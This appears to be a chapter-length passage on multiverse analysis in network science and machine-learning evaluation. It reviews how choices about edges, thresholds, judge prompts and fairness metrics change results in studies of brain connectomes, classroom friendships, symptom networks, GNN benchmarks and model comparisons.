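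Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, a rough sign of neural activity, in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue. To build a network, an analyst groups the cubes into regions, which become the nodes, and averages the signal within each region. The analyst then measures how closely the signals in each pair of regions rise and fall together, usually with the Pearson correlation, and drops the weaker pairs. With 200 regions there are 19,900 pairs, so keeping the strongest 5% leaves 995 edges.

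An absolute threshold can produce a very different network from a rule that keeps a fixed share of pairs. Suppose all of a person's correlations are 0.1 lower in a second scan. Keeping the strongest 5% of pairs gives the same edges as before. A threshold of 0.3 removes every pair that was between 0.3 and 0.4 in the first scan, although the pattern of correlations has not changed.

Luppi, Gellersen and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic evaluation of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics*, combined the options at six steps into 768 pipelines:

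| Step | Options |
|---|---|
| Signal shared by the whole brain | Remove it or keep it |
| Type of region | Three kinds of brain atlas, or overlapping maps computed from the scans |
| Number of regions | About 100, 200 or 300–400 |
| Strength of a pair | Pearson correlation, or mutual information, which also detects relationships that are not straight lines |
| Filter | Keep 5%, 10% or 20% of pairs; match the density of the brain's physical wiring; apply a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5; or use one of two methods that balance efficiency against wiring cost |
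| Weights | Keep them or discard them |

Luppi and colleagues checked each of the 768 pipelines against facts they considered safe, rather than testing whether a published finding held in all of them. For example, two scans of the same person within an hour should give similar networks, and general anaesthesia should change the network. These checks don't depend on any new finding, so researchers can use them to choose a pipeline without the circularity of keeping only the pipelines that agree with a hypothesis.

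The study compared networks using portrait divergence. For each distance, this measure counts how many nodes in each network have one other node that far away, how many have two, and so on, then calculates how much the two networks' counts differ. It ranges from 0 for identical counts to 1. The worst pipelines produced more than five times as much divergence between scans of the same person as the best ones.

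| Requirement | Pipelines that met it |
|---|---|
| Among the best 20% for similarity between repeat scans of the same person | 154 |
| Anaesthesia changes the network more than a repeat scan does, in two datasets | 85 |
| For at least half of people, their own two networks are more alike than theirs and other people's | 609 |
| Divergence is not correlated with head movement | 566 |
| No network loses all its edges | 700 |

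Only nine pipelines met all five requirements. Only the best fifth of pipelines can meet the first requirement, however good the rest are. Relaxing it to the best half raises the total from nine to 35. Luppi and colleagues note that 71 of the rejected pipelines failed just one requirement in one dataset.

Nine is also about the number expected if the five requirements were unrelated, since multiplying their pass rates gives 9.1 pipelines out of 768. So meeting all five is not, on its own, strong evidence that a pipeline is sound. The features the nine share are more informative. All of them use Pearson correlation and keep the weights, and five of the nine also use the same filter, orthogonal minimum spanning trees (OMST), which keeps the network in one piece and can retain a weak edge if it provides a useful shortcut.

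Luppi and colleagues calculate a probability of only 0.00004 that five or more of nine randomly chosen pipelines would share one such combination. This calculation treats the pipelines as independent, but those that differ only in the brain atlas are likely to pass or fail together, so the evidence is weaker than this probability implies. The combination also doesn't guarantee a pass, since 19 of the 24 pipelines that use it failed.

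The type and number of regions mattered much less. Every combination of the two appeared at least once among the 35 pipelines that met the looser standard. Pipelines ranked similarly across datasets for similarity between repeat scans (rank correlations from 0.73 to 0.97), so an analyst can learn something about a pipeline from other people's scans.

### The same wrong answer twice

Of the five tests, the anaesthesia test is the closest to an ordinary research finding. In both datasets, 85 pipelines found the expected effect, that a person's awake and anaesthetised scans differ more than two of their awake scans. Another 38 found a significant effect in the opposite direction in both datasets, 455 found no significant difference in either, and the remaining 190 gave mixed results.

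All the pipelines that were wrong in both datasets used an absolute threshold. A researcher using one of these pipelines could repeat the study on new patients, get the same result, and become more confident in a false conclusion. Luppi and colleagues point out that averaging many such studies would not remove the error.

However, the two tests are not fully independent, because both compare anaesthetised patients with the same group of awake people from a third dataset. A pipeline that exaggerates the differences between that group's scans would produce the wrong result both times. Comparing each group of patients with people scanned twice while awake on the same machine would be more convincing.

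Sixty-eight pipelines removed every edge from at least one person's network, and all of them combined mutual information with an absolute threshold. This never happened with Pearson correlation. The two measures have different scales, so a threshold of 0.3 does not mean the same thing for both. Mutual information and absolute thresholds may each be defensible, but combining them is not.

Luppi and colleagues' 768 pipelines cover only part of the process, because they start from scans that were already cleaned. *Moving beyond processing and analysis related variation* compared five packages for cleaning scans and found only moderate agreement between them on the same data.

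### Brain networks as input to GNNs

*Defining and Benchmarking a Data-Centric Design Space for Brain Graph Construction* (Ge, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines how such choices affect a GNN's accuracy. With the HCP1200 scans, the models predicted either a person's gender from scans taken at rest or which of seven tasks the person was doing. With the ABIDE scans, they predicted whether a person had an autism diagnosis. The standard network kept the top 5% of Pearson correlations as edges and used each region's correlations with all regions as its features.

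They varied three stages. In signal processing, they kept only the peaks of each region's signal, using two definitions of a peak, and either preserved each peak's size or replaced it with a 1. To choose edges, they either replaced Pearson correlation with Spearman or Kendall correlation, which use the order of the values and are therefore less sensitive to outliers, or gave everyone the same edges. To build features, they added correlations between one region's signal and another's a few time points later, and labels showing which correlation measures supported each edge.

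The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over three GNNs and two or three numbers of regions:

| Construction | HCP, gender | HCP, task | ABIDE, autism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3 | 94.3 | 62.5 |
| Spearman correlation | 76.8 | 94.6 | 63.0 |
| Kendall correlation | 78.1 | 94.6 | 62.9 |
| Top 30% of signal, as 0 or 1 | 78.2 | 93.8 | 61.3 |
| Signal above one standard deviation, as 0 or 1 | 78.2 | 92.3 | 63.0 |

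Kendall correlation improved the average on all three tasks, but by less than two points. Keeping only the peaks improved gender prediction but made the task predictions worse. Ge and colleagues conclude that no strategy is best in every case.

Some settings had opposite effects on the two collections. One construction combined labelled edges with correlations at a lag of five time points. Among 12 constructions, its average rank was 2.3 on both HCP tasks and 11.8 on ABIDE. Five time points cover about 3.6 seconds in HCP but about 10 seconds in ABIDE, whose scanners recorded less often. The same lag setting therefore measures different things in the two collections, just as a batch of 200 events covers a shorter period in a busy dataset than in a quiet one.

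The order of the GNNs also changed with the construction on ABIDE. These are the accuracies with 200 regions:

| Construction | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Pearson) | 60.0 ± 2.9 | 62.1 ± 2.7 | 62.3 ± 1.7 |
| Spearman correlation | 61.9 ± 1.8 | 65.2 ± 2.7 | 60.9 ± 2.0 |
| Kendall correlation | 62.1 ± 3.0 | 63.1 ± 1.5 | 61.1 ± 1.9 |
| Signal above one standard deviation, as 0 or 1 | 65.9 ± 2.1 | 63.0 ± 4.9 | 63.8 ± 2.4 |

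Each GNN comes first in at least one row, so a researcher who tried only one construction could recommend any of the three. But most of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs, so the changes in order may be largely noise. On the HCP task data, where accuracy was much higher and less variable, GraphSAGE came first, GAT second and GCN third with either 400 or 1,000 regions, under Pearson correlation, Kendall correlation and all four ways of keeping the peaks.

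Ge and colleagues did not include a feature-only baseline, so their results do not show whether the edges helped. This matters more than usual because each region's features already contain its correlation with every other region.

In their comparison on the HCP task data, labelled edges were slightly more accurate than the standard construction on the six runs completed with both, averaging 93.6% against 93.3%. Averaging all completed runs reverses the order, because the standard construction's average rises to 94.3%. That average includes three more runs, in which the GNNs used 1,000 regions. All three GNNs ran out of memory at that size with labelled edges, and these were the runs with the highest accuracy under the standard construction.

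### Estimating a multiverse from 50 pipelines

Dafflon, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *A guided multiverse study of neuroimaging analyses*, tried to map a multiverse without fully evaluating every specification. They used a surrogate model, which takes little compute and predicts how well a specification would score. Their first multiverse had 544 pipelines for predicting age in people aged 14 to 26. It combined two corrections for unwanted signals, 17 thresholds and 16 network measures, such as how often a region lies on the shortest path between others.

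Dafflon and colleagues first arranged the pipelines on a map, placing two pipelines close together if they agreed on which participants had similar brains. They then scored ten random pipelines and fitted a Gaussian process, which estimates the score at any point on the map from nearby scores, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. They used these estimates to choose the next pipeline to score, updated them with the result, and repeated this until they had scored 50 pipelines. A setting controls whether the search favours areas where the estimates are uncertain or areas where they are high.

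They also scored all the pipelines to check the estimates. The rank correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.40 for age and 0.55 for a second multiverse of 384 pipelines that classified autism in the ABIDE data. The choice of pipeline made little difference to age predictions, with average errors from 2.22 to 2.62 years. For autism, the AUC ranged from about 0.4, which is worse than chance, to about 0.7.

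Correlations of this size can guide a search but are too low to replace actual results from untested pipelines. When Dafflon and colleagues repeated the autism search from 20 random starting points, the selected pipelines had AUCs from 0.47 to 0.76. Only three of the 20 used tangent projection, the connectivity measure that gave the most reliable results across the whole multiverse.

A search for high scores also gives a biased picture of the multiverse, because it visits good pipelines more often than bad ones. A random sample avoids this bias. The search also saves less work than it seems to, since to draw the map, Dafflon and colleagues had to build networks with every pipeline for some participants. Unlike many of the studies of thresholds and time windows, they used separate groups of people to draw the map, search it and test the selected pipeline, so the search could not benefit from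 the test data.

### Friendships in 34 classrooms

The classroom data come from Beffel and Neal's 2023 study of 677 children in second to fourth grade at five Chicago schools. Children reported which children in their class often spent time together, and the researchers combined their answers into one network per classroom. The children also named classmates who, for example, helped others join a group, and the researchers used these answers to give each child a prosocial score from 0 to 100.

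Beffel and Neal tested whether prosocial children have more ties and whether children with similar prosocial scores are more likely to be tied. They fitted an exponential random graph model, the kind that Tsur and Lazer found sensitive to thresholds, to each classroom. The pooled results supported both claims. A score 10 points higher multiplied the odds of a tie by about 1.6, apart from the effect of similarity. A difference of 10 points between two children reduced their odds of a tie by about 21%, but the 95% interval, from 3% to 36%, only just excluded zero.

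Linde and colleagues reran the analysis under 324 specifications:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Children with no ties | Include a term for them, remove them, or leave out the term |
| Difference between two children's scores | Absolute or squared |
| Weight given to additional shared friends | The original setting, slightly higher or slightly lower |
| Estimation procedure | Six variants |
| Random seed | Three values |

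The link between prosocial behaviour and ties held in all but five of the 324 specifications. The tendency of similar children to have ties with each other held in only 47, and in the rest the interval included zero.

The distance measure had the clearest effect on the similarity result, which held in 41 of the 162 specifications with absolute differences but only 6 of the 162 with squared differences. By the absolute measure, two children 40 points apart are four times as far apart as two who are 10 points apart. By the squared measure, they are 16 times as far apart, so the squared measure depends mostly on the few pairs with very different scores. Linde and colleagues also report much smaller estimates with squared differences, but these are in different units, so their size is not evidence of a weaker effect.

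The distance measure doesn't explain everything, though. Even with the original absolute measure, the similarity result lost support in three quarters of specifications, partly because many of the models failed to converge, meaning that the estimation procedure never reached a stable solution.

In the original study, the models for only 12 of the 34 classrooms converged and fitted the data acceptably. Beffel and Neal had inspected each model by eye, but the multiverse required 11,016 classroom models, too many for Linde and colleagues to inspect that way. They instead discarded any model that took more than two minutes to run, produced certain warnings, failed a convergence test or fitted much worse than a model without the predictors. This left between 3 and 12 classrooms in each specification.

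With fewer classrooms, the pooled interval is wider and more likely to include zero. All five exceptions to the prosocial result had three or four classrooms, and the similarity result was also supported less often when fewer classrooms remained. Some specifications may disagree with the original because they used less data rather than because the modelling choice changed the relationship. Comparing specifications on the same classrooms would separate these explanations, if the models converged for enough classrooms under every specification.

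The failures also limit the stable result, the link between prosocial behaviour and ties, which held in 319 of 324 specifications. None of the specifications used more than 12 of the 34 classrooms, and three classrooms could never be included because some of their prosocial scores were missing. If models converge more easily in classrooms with certain kinds of friendship, the conclusion may not apply to the rest. The 324 specifications also contain only 18 different models, each estimated with 18 combinations of procedure and seed, so the 319 agreements are weaker evidence than they appear.

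Linde and colleagues found another problem when they reran the study, one that the published paper did not show. Beffel and Neal wrote that they had included a term for isolated children in every classroom that had any, but at least one such classroom lacked the term.

The 324 specifications varied how the researchers modelled the networks, but none changed the edge rule, which determines how reports become ties. Beffel and Neal had published the finished networks but not the raw survey answers, so Linde and colleagues could not test, for example, what would happen if more classmates had to report a tie before it counted.

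### Networks of symptoms and moods

In a symptom network, the nodes are variables such as stress or sadness, and an edge is a statistical association between two of them. With repeated measurements, each person can have their own network. Some edges link a variable at one measurement to another variable at the next, and others link variables at the same moment.

Siepe and Heck (2025), in *Multiverse Analysis for Dynamic Network Models*, tested GIMME, a popular method for building these networks. GIMME first adds edges that improve the model's fit for a large enough share of all participants. It then sorts people into subgroups and repeats this step within each one. Finally, it adds edges to each person's network until the fit is good enough. Its settings therefore act as an edge rule.

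Siepe and Heck varied seven settings: the share of people required for a group edge, the share required for a subgroup edge, the cut-offs for four measures of fit, and how many of those measures a network must satisfy. They ran the resulting 3,888 specifications on data from two published studies with 199 participants in total. In their small simulation, changing the fit cut-offs made little difference to how well GIMME recovered known networks. This supports treating different cut-offs as equivalent, an assumption few multiverse analyses check.

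| Result | Personality data | Emotion data |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 94 | 105 |
| Average measurements per person | 91 | 62 |
| Specifications with the same number of group edges as the reference | 92% | About half |
| Specifications with the same subgroups as the reference | All | Half |
| Average number of edges per person that differ from the reference | 1.7 | 8.9 |
| People whose most central variable matched the reference in under a third of specifications (edges over time / same moment) | 12 / 6 | 30 / 29 |

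The main conclusion was stable in the personality data, which came from people with personality disorders. The reference analysis found one group edge, from stress to negative mood, and most specifications found only that edge. In the emotion data, half of the specifications found four or five group edges instead of one. Half also divided people into subgroups that barely resembled the original ones.

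Results for individuals were less stable than group results in both datasets. This matters for treatment because some researchers suggest targeting a patient's most central variable. For nearly three in ten people in the emotion data, the most central variable matched the reference in fewer than a third of specifications. Requiring networks to satisfy more measures of fit also made them denser, so this setting could affect comparisons of how densely connected two patients' symptoms are.

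Siepe and Heck found by accident that setting the threshold for subgroup edges at 50%, instead of the 51% used in the original emotion study, changed 128 edges across the participants' networks. A single extra subgroup edge caused these changes, because GIMME adds edges in sequence and each addition affects the next.

Models failed much less often than in the classroom study. Every model converged in the personality data. In the emotion data, one person's model failed in 1,335 specifications and two people's models failed in 63, so missing results are unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

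Removing long-term trends from the personality data before the analysis raised the number of subgroups from three to seven. Siepe and Heck left this choice out of the multiverse because there can be good reasons to remove a trend or keep it, so the options are not interchangeable. The perfect agreement on subgroups in the table therefore holds only for data with the trends left in.

Chance variation in the data is another reason for caution about individual edges. *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks (2026)* reanalysed 293 networks from 126 papers without varying the pipeline. For each possible edge, it calculated a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if the edge exists divided by their probability if it does not.

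About a third of the edges had inconclusive evidence, with a Bayes factor between 1/3 and 3. About half had weak evidence for or against the edge, and fewer than 20% had strong evidence either way. The evidence was stronger in networks based on relatively large samples. A network of 20 symptoms has 190 possible edges, so even a fairly large sample may contain little information about each one. The reanalysis concludes that readers should be cautious about single edges, not that the published networks are wrong. When the evidence for an edge is weak, a small change in a threshold can easily add or remove it.

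### Where the disagreement came from

In all three fields, a few decisions caused much of the disagreement. For brain networks, how analysts measured and filtered edges mattered far more than how they divided the brain into regions. For classroom networks, the measure of similarity mattered most, and for symptom networks, the group threshold and the number of fit measures did. Analysts could not have identified all of these decisions from another field's results, which is a good reason to vary several decisions before concentrating on one.

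The classroom and symptom studies also suggest that findings averaged over many people are more stable than details such as which variable is most central for one patient. This does not always hold in the brain studies. Anaesthesia drastically affects the whole brain, yet only 85 of 768 pipelines detected its effect in both datasets. Those pipelines varied the definition of an edge, which the classroom study could not do, so the classroom study's most stable result might be less stable if someone rebuilt the friendships from the original survey answers.

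## Applying the method to comparisons of models

To test a claim that model X beats model Y, the analyst trains both models on the same network in each specification, scores them on the same test items, and subtracts Y's score from X's to get the outcome. A useful report gives the distribution of these differences, the share of specifications in which X scores higher, and the decisions that change which model scores higher.

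Ge and colleagues' autism results can be read this way. With 200 brain regions, GCN's accuracy minus GAT's was −2.1 points with the standard network, −3.3 with Spearman correlation, −1.0 with Kendall correlation and +2.9 when only the signal's peaks counted. GCN wins in one of four specifications, and the signal processing changes the winner while the type of correlation does not. (With this much variation between runs, the reversal may still be noise.)

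A comparison of models should report the share of specifications in which one model wins separately from the share in which it wins clearly. Gao and Xiao make a similar distinction in their reassessment of published findings. For one paper, 95% of specifications kept the published sign, but only 3% were also statistically significant.

An analyst can find the decisions that change the winner by comparing specifications that differ in only one decision. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* measures a decision's importance by taking the spread of results within each set of such specifications and averaging over the sets. The same comparison can show whether a decision changes the sign of the difference between two models. In the six-person grid, switching between weighted and unweighted votes changes whether the network rule beats the baseline at two of the three thresholds. Comparing average estimates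 can miss a decision whose effect depends on the other decisions. In the hurricane data, taking the logarithm of damage barely changed the average estimate, yet it ranked third of seven decisions by the spread measure.

### A reversal and a noise baseline

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran a small, complete multiverse for one comparison, although it involved no network. GPT-4.1 judged answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 coding and mathematics prompts, under eight versions of its instructions. A score above 50 favours GPT-4.1 mini:

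| Judge's output | Original criteria | Original, with task description | Accuracy first | Accuracy first, with task description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, then verdict | 53.45 | 53.87 | 52.96 | 53.09 |
| Verdict only | 49.36 | 49.92 | 49.48 | 49.74 |

GPT-4.1 mini wins in four of the eight versions, and only the output format changes the winner. The four losses are narrow enough to call ties. The verdict-only version with the original criteria also left out some other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause of the change.

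Yorke also reran every version without changing anything. The scores moved by at most 1.3 points, so this variation does not explain a drop of about four points. But three identical runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models, because several others had nearly the same score. Without the reruns, an analyst could easily have attributed a move from 11th to 7th to a change in the instructions. In a network study, running several random seeds on each network serves the same purpose.

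### Ranking more than two models

When a multiverse analysis compares many models, each specification produces a ranking. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival. The reanalysis varied which of 18 datasets to include, how to measure performance, how to fill in scores for failed runs, and how to combine scores across datasets. Across the 288 combinations, eight methods came first at least once, and ten came last or joint last at least once. Even a reference method that used no information about individual patients reached third place.

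The results were less arbitrary than the range of ranks suggests. One method, Clinical Only, came first or second in about half of the combinations. The choice of performance measure was also one of the two most influential decisions. One measure assesses only how well a method orders patients by risk, while the other also assesses whether its predicted probabilities are accurate. A multiverse analysis that ranks methods should report results for such measures separately.

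Kendall's tau can measure how closely each ranking agrees with the published one. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) instead gives each model a range of plausible ranks. For 15 language models, the ranges overlapped almost completely on abstract algebra questions but formed clear groups on high school macroeconomics.

Rankings of GNNs also depend on which networks a study includes. In *GraphNetz*, da Costa and Modenesi (2026) trained four GNNs with ten seeds each. Graph Transformer beat GCN by 1.7 points on the CiteSeer citation network, but lost to it by 1.7 points on Cora and 3.0 on PubMed. All three differences were significant, so a result can be consistent across seeds on one network and reverse on another. Across ten varied tasks, the four GNNs' average ranks did not differ significantly. With so few tasks, the test could detect only gaps of at least 1.48 ranks, and the largest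 gap was 0.80, so the GNNs may still differ.

### Swapping predictions in every specification

The joint test on rebuilt data is usually too expensive for GNNs. A paired swap test needs only the predictions that the analyst has already saved. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (2022) describes the version for a single specification. If it makes no difference which model produced which prediction, then swapping the two models' predictions on any test item gives an equally likely result. For a multiverse, the analyst can proceed as follows:

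1. Flip a coin for each test item.
2. If it lands heads, swap X's and Y's predictions for that item in every specification.
3. Recompute all the differences and a summary chosen in advance, such as their average.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and count how often the summary is at least as far from zero as the real one.

Flipping one coin per item preserves the similarity between specifications. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) includes a similar step that swaps an input's scores for all systems together.

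Suppose the feature-only baseline in the six-person example gets persons 2 and 5 wrong. The table counts correct predictions over the six specifications:

| Person | Network rule | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

The network rule leads by 5 in total. Swapping a person's predictions reverses the sign of their difference, and there are 64 ways to swap or not swap six people. In 40 of them the total is at least 5 away from zero, so *p* is 0.63. Swapping each person's predictions independently in each specification would give 0.36, which is too low because it treats six results for the same person as independent evidence.

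The test assumes that every specification has the same test items and, in link prediction, the same correct answers.

The assumption that the items are independent is harder to meet. Connected nodes tend to be misclassified together, and *Correcting evaluation bias of relational classifiers with network cross validation* warns that the dependencies that help models predict also affect conclusions about their performance. If errors cluster, the analyst can swap whole clusters. On the Elliptic data, for example, the analyst could flip one coin for each of the 15 test snapshots, because no edges connect them. This leaves far fewer units than swapping single transactions, so a difference would have to be fairly consistent across snapshots to be significant.

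The test also treats the trained models as fixed. Averaging each model's correctness on each item over several seeds reduces the influence of any one run, but a new training set could still change the result. The result also depends on the choice of summary. If X wins by a lot in half the specifications and loses by as much in the rest, the average difference is zero, and a test of the average would detect neither effect.

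Testing each specification separately can give conflicting conclusions about significance. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two research assistants, Gemini DeepResearch and OpenAI DeepResearch, on 65 questions, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges. Both judges favoured Gemini DeepResearch, but its lead was significant only with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*p* = 0.003), not with Gemini 3 Flash (*p* = 0.219). A joint swap test would combine the two judges' results without letting the analyst choose a judge after seeing them.

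### Tuning and robustness testing

Tuning and multiverse analysis both run a model on many networks. In tuning, the analyst picks the network with the best validation score and reports only that network's test score, whereas in a multiverse analysis the analyst reports the test scores from every network in the declared set.

Picking the network by its test score inflates that score. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 72 networks, and the test set has 1,000 nodes. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The best of 72 scores exceeds the true accuracy by roughly

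$$2.4\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error and $\rho$ the correlation between scores on different networks. With independent scores, the excess would be 3 points. Scores on the same test nodes are usually correlated, and a correlation of 0.75 halves the excess to 1.5 points. That is still as large as many of the gaps between GNNs. Picking on separate validation data avoids this inflation, although *TACO-Graph* repeats a warning that validation scores can be an unreliable guide when the data are split by time.

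Even without such luck, a comparison is unfair if the analyst picks the best network for only one model. In the invented scores from the earlier example of ranking reversals, model A scored 0.84, 0.80 and 0.74 on three networks, and model B scored 0.80, 0.76 and 0.76. If A gets network 1 and B gets network 3, A appears to lead by 0.08. When both use the same network, A leads by 0.04 on networks 1 and 2 and trails by 0.02 on network 3.

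Two designs compare models fairly, but they test different claims. Running both models on each network tests which model is better given that network. Selecting a network separately for each model on validation data, with the same number of attempts, tests which model is better after tuning.

Nießl and colleagues also simulated a less deliberate form of selection. For each method, they went through the four decisions in turn and kept whichever option gave that method the best rank. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank from among all 288 combinations, and 11 needed changes to no more than two decisions. A researcher who adjusts a benchmark a little after seeing the results can therefore raise a method's rank nearly as much as one who searches every combination.

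### The first machine-learning multiverse

Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, introduced multiverse analysis to machine learning. Many settings of a neural network are continuous, so no one can run every specification. Bell and colleagues therefore run a spread-out initial set and fit a Gaussian process, the kind of surrogate that Dafflon and colleagues used for brain networks. They choose the next specification $x$ to minimize the uncertainty left over the whole space:

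$$x^* = \arg\min_x \int \sigma^2(p \mid X \cup \{x\})\,dp$$

Here $X$ is the set of specifications already run, and $\sigma^2(p \mid \cdot)$ is the surrogate's variance at point $p$. In a small demonstration that varied two settings of a classifier, a search for high scores found one good region. Exploration with the same number of runs showed that this region was part of a long plateau of equally good combinations.

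Earlier researchers had disagreed about which method trains neural networks better, Adam or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. In their first case study, Bell and colleagues trained an image classifier both ways, varied the learning rate (the size of each training step) and a small constant in Adam, and recorded the difference in test accuracy. SGD was more accurate over a broad middle range of learning rates, while Adam was more accurate below 0.001 and at the highest rates tested, where the estimates were less certain. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the difference, and the constant for almost none.

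In each comparison, SGD and Adam had the same learning rate, but the two methods often work best at different rates, and a practitioner would tune each one. The result shows that the learning rate can determine which method performs better, but not that either is better after tuning. Bell and colleagues suggest that the choice between them may matter little with a suitable learning rate.

In the second case study, Bell and colleagues examined reports that models trained on large batches do worse on new data. They varied batch size and learning rate across three models and three image datasets. On two of the datasets, models kept their accuracy at larger batch sizes as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. They found no consistent evidence that large batches make models less accurate on new data.

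The evidence that the two settings interact is weaker than the study's conclusion suggests. The Bayes factor was 0.58, or 0.34 without the third dataset, and both values are usually considered inconclusive. Of the 224 runs, 124 failed to converge or did not fit the training data closely enough to count. No model learned to classify new images from the third dataset. Each combination of settings had only one run, so the study did not measure variation between seeds directly.

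Later researchers have applied the idea to other kinds of models. *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis* (2024) starts from a set of Bayesian models and filters it step by step instead of mapping it with a surrogate. In a 2026 multiverse of a text-classification study, Linde and colleagues found that the learning algorithm caused most of the variation, although most estimates kept the original direction. They plotted the linear and logistic regressions separately because the two estimate different quantities.

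### Fairness scores for an unchanged model

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) applied multiverse analysis to fairness. Their models predicted which low-income people in a US census survey had public health insurance. The fairness score is the larger of two gaps between racial groups, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates. It ranges from 0, when the groups have equal rates, to 1, the largest possible gap.

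Nine decisions about data and modelling produced 61,440 pipelines, whose fairness scores ranged from 0 to 1. Fairness was only weakly related to F1, so many models with similar F1 scores differed greatly in fairness.

Simson and colleagues then kept each model's predictions fixed and changed only the evaluation. They combined two ways of grouping people by race, two rules about excluding small groups, and seven choices of whom to include, which gave 28 evaluations. For 94.5% of models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation had scores ranging from 0.02 to 1.00.

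These results show how easily someone could make an unfair model look fair, which Simson and colleagues call fairness hacking. They do not show that all 28 evaluations are equally good answers to the same question. Comparing the white majority with everyone else is different from finding the largest gap between any two groups. Simson and colleagues also advise against excluding small groups. The largest gap can depend on very few people, since the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data. To claim that one model is fairer than another, an analyst should first choose the groups and population, then evaluate both models in the same way.

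Simson and colleagues used functional ANOVA to find the most important decisions. *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, which Simson co-wrote, later showed how that method can fail. In an artificial multiverse, two decisions each raised or lowered accuracy by 5 points, depending on how the other was set, and a third always changed it by 4 points. Functional ANOVA ranked the third decision as the most important because its random forest underestimated the interaction between the other two. Comparing specifications directly ranked the decisions correctly.

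### The cost of 72 networks

Even a modest network study can take a lot of computing time. Three edge rules, three weightings, four time windows and two filters make 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72 networks. Training six models on each with ten seeds takes 4,320 runs. At ten minutes per run, that is 720 hours, or 30 days on one processor. Trying 20 settings for each model on each network, with one seed, adds 8,640 runs and brings the total to 90 days.

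Some of these runs are unnecessary. For example, a feature-only baseline needs 10 runs instead of 720. Cutting the number of seeds is riskier. Da Costa and Modenesi point out that with five seeds, a common rank-based test comparing four models in pairs cannot give a corrected p-value below about 0.375, even if one model wins every time. With ten seeds, the minimum is about 0.012.

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs further is to sample networks at random and run every model on each sampled network. Sampling runs separately for each model would break the pairing. A sample of 24 networks reduces the 4,320 runs to 1,440 and estimates the share of networks on which X wins to within about 16 percentage points. Simson and colleagues found that a 1% sample of their multiverse, about 614 pipelines, identified the most important decisions almost perfectly but ranked the minor ones poorly.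 Because 1% of 72 networks is less than one network, the number of specifications sampled matters more than the percentage.

A surrogate can also reduce the number of runs needed, but it may fit badly. In *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, a linear model explained about 82% of the variation in the fertility multiverse but only 49% in the hurricane multiverse. An analyst should therefore check a surrogate's predictions on some networks that were not used to fit it.

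*TACO-Graph* (October 2026) takes a third approach, testing constructions on small subsets of the data. For each of five datasets, it draws subsets of 1,000 rows, builds every valid network from them, and trains a small GraphSAGE model on each network. A decision tree then learns to predict scores from the choice of nodes, edges and text. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores on separately drawn subsets was 0.95 to 0.98 for node classification and 0.81 to 0.98 for question answering. Scoring every construction took as much computing as 2.5 to 9.3 full-size runs for node classification and 8 to 27.5 for question answering.

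For node classification, however, the test subsets were as small as the training subsets, so these correlations do not show that the ranking would hold on the full network. Subset size can affect some edge rules more than others. If a rule joins nodes that share an attribute, a node in a random 5% sample keeps on average only 5% of its neighbours, but if a rule joins each node to five others, the node still has at least five. An analyst should check the ranking by running a few constructions at full size. *TACO-Graph* also used only one GNN for node classification. Comparing two GNNs would require scoring both on every subset and checking whether the difference between their scores, as well as each score, stays the same at full size.

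The rules did not always transfer to other data. Predictions from a tree trained on question answering about toys had a rank correlation of −0.26 with the results for research papers.

### What to release

To rebuild a network, other researchers need more than a description of the edge rule. A complete release would include:

| Part | What to release |
|---|---|
| Records | The raw records, with their version and download date |
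| Nodes | Who or what qualifies, and how the study treats isolated nodes |
| Edges | The exact rule, every parameter, and how it breaks ties |
| Weights and filters | The formulas, cut-offs and order of steps |
| Time | The start and end of each window, with the time zone |
| Networks | The edge list for every specification, including those that failed |
| Models | Data splits, seeds, tuning ranges and software versions |
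| Results | Each model's validation scores and its prediction for every test item |

The saved predictions let a reader run the swap test or try another score without training any models. If the records are private, as emails usually are, researchers may be able to release message counts between anonymous people so that others can at least vary the threshold. If even the counts could identify someone, researchers can release the code with artificial records that show how it works.

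*TACO-Graph* is a good example of how to state edge rules. For instance, it joins two texts if the cosine similarity of their representations is at least 0.75, names the language model that produces those representations, and rejects any network with more than 200,000 edges. However, another of its rules joins each node to the five nodes whose numbers of edges are closest to its own. Many nodes may tie for those five places, and the written rule doesn't specify how to choose among them, though the published code may.

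Software that changes over time also needs a fixed version. Yorke names the exact versions of GPT-4.1 and the test data used in the main experiment, and the release includes the judge's raw output from every run. An earlier part of the study used a model name without a fixed version, so differences between its reruns three months apart may also reflect changes to the model. When a language model extracts a network's edges from text, researchers should release the extracted edges as well as the prompt, because running the prompt again may produce a different network.

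## What agreement across specifications does and does not show

Suppose a multiverse analysis finds that model X beats model Y on 65 of 72 networks. The usual case for calling that result robust runs as follows:

1. Every specification on the list is defensible.
2. They all test the same claim.
3. The list is fair to the range of options that analysts could defend.
4. Most of the specifications agree.
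5. The finding is therefore robust.

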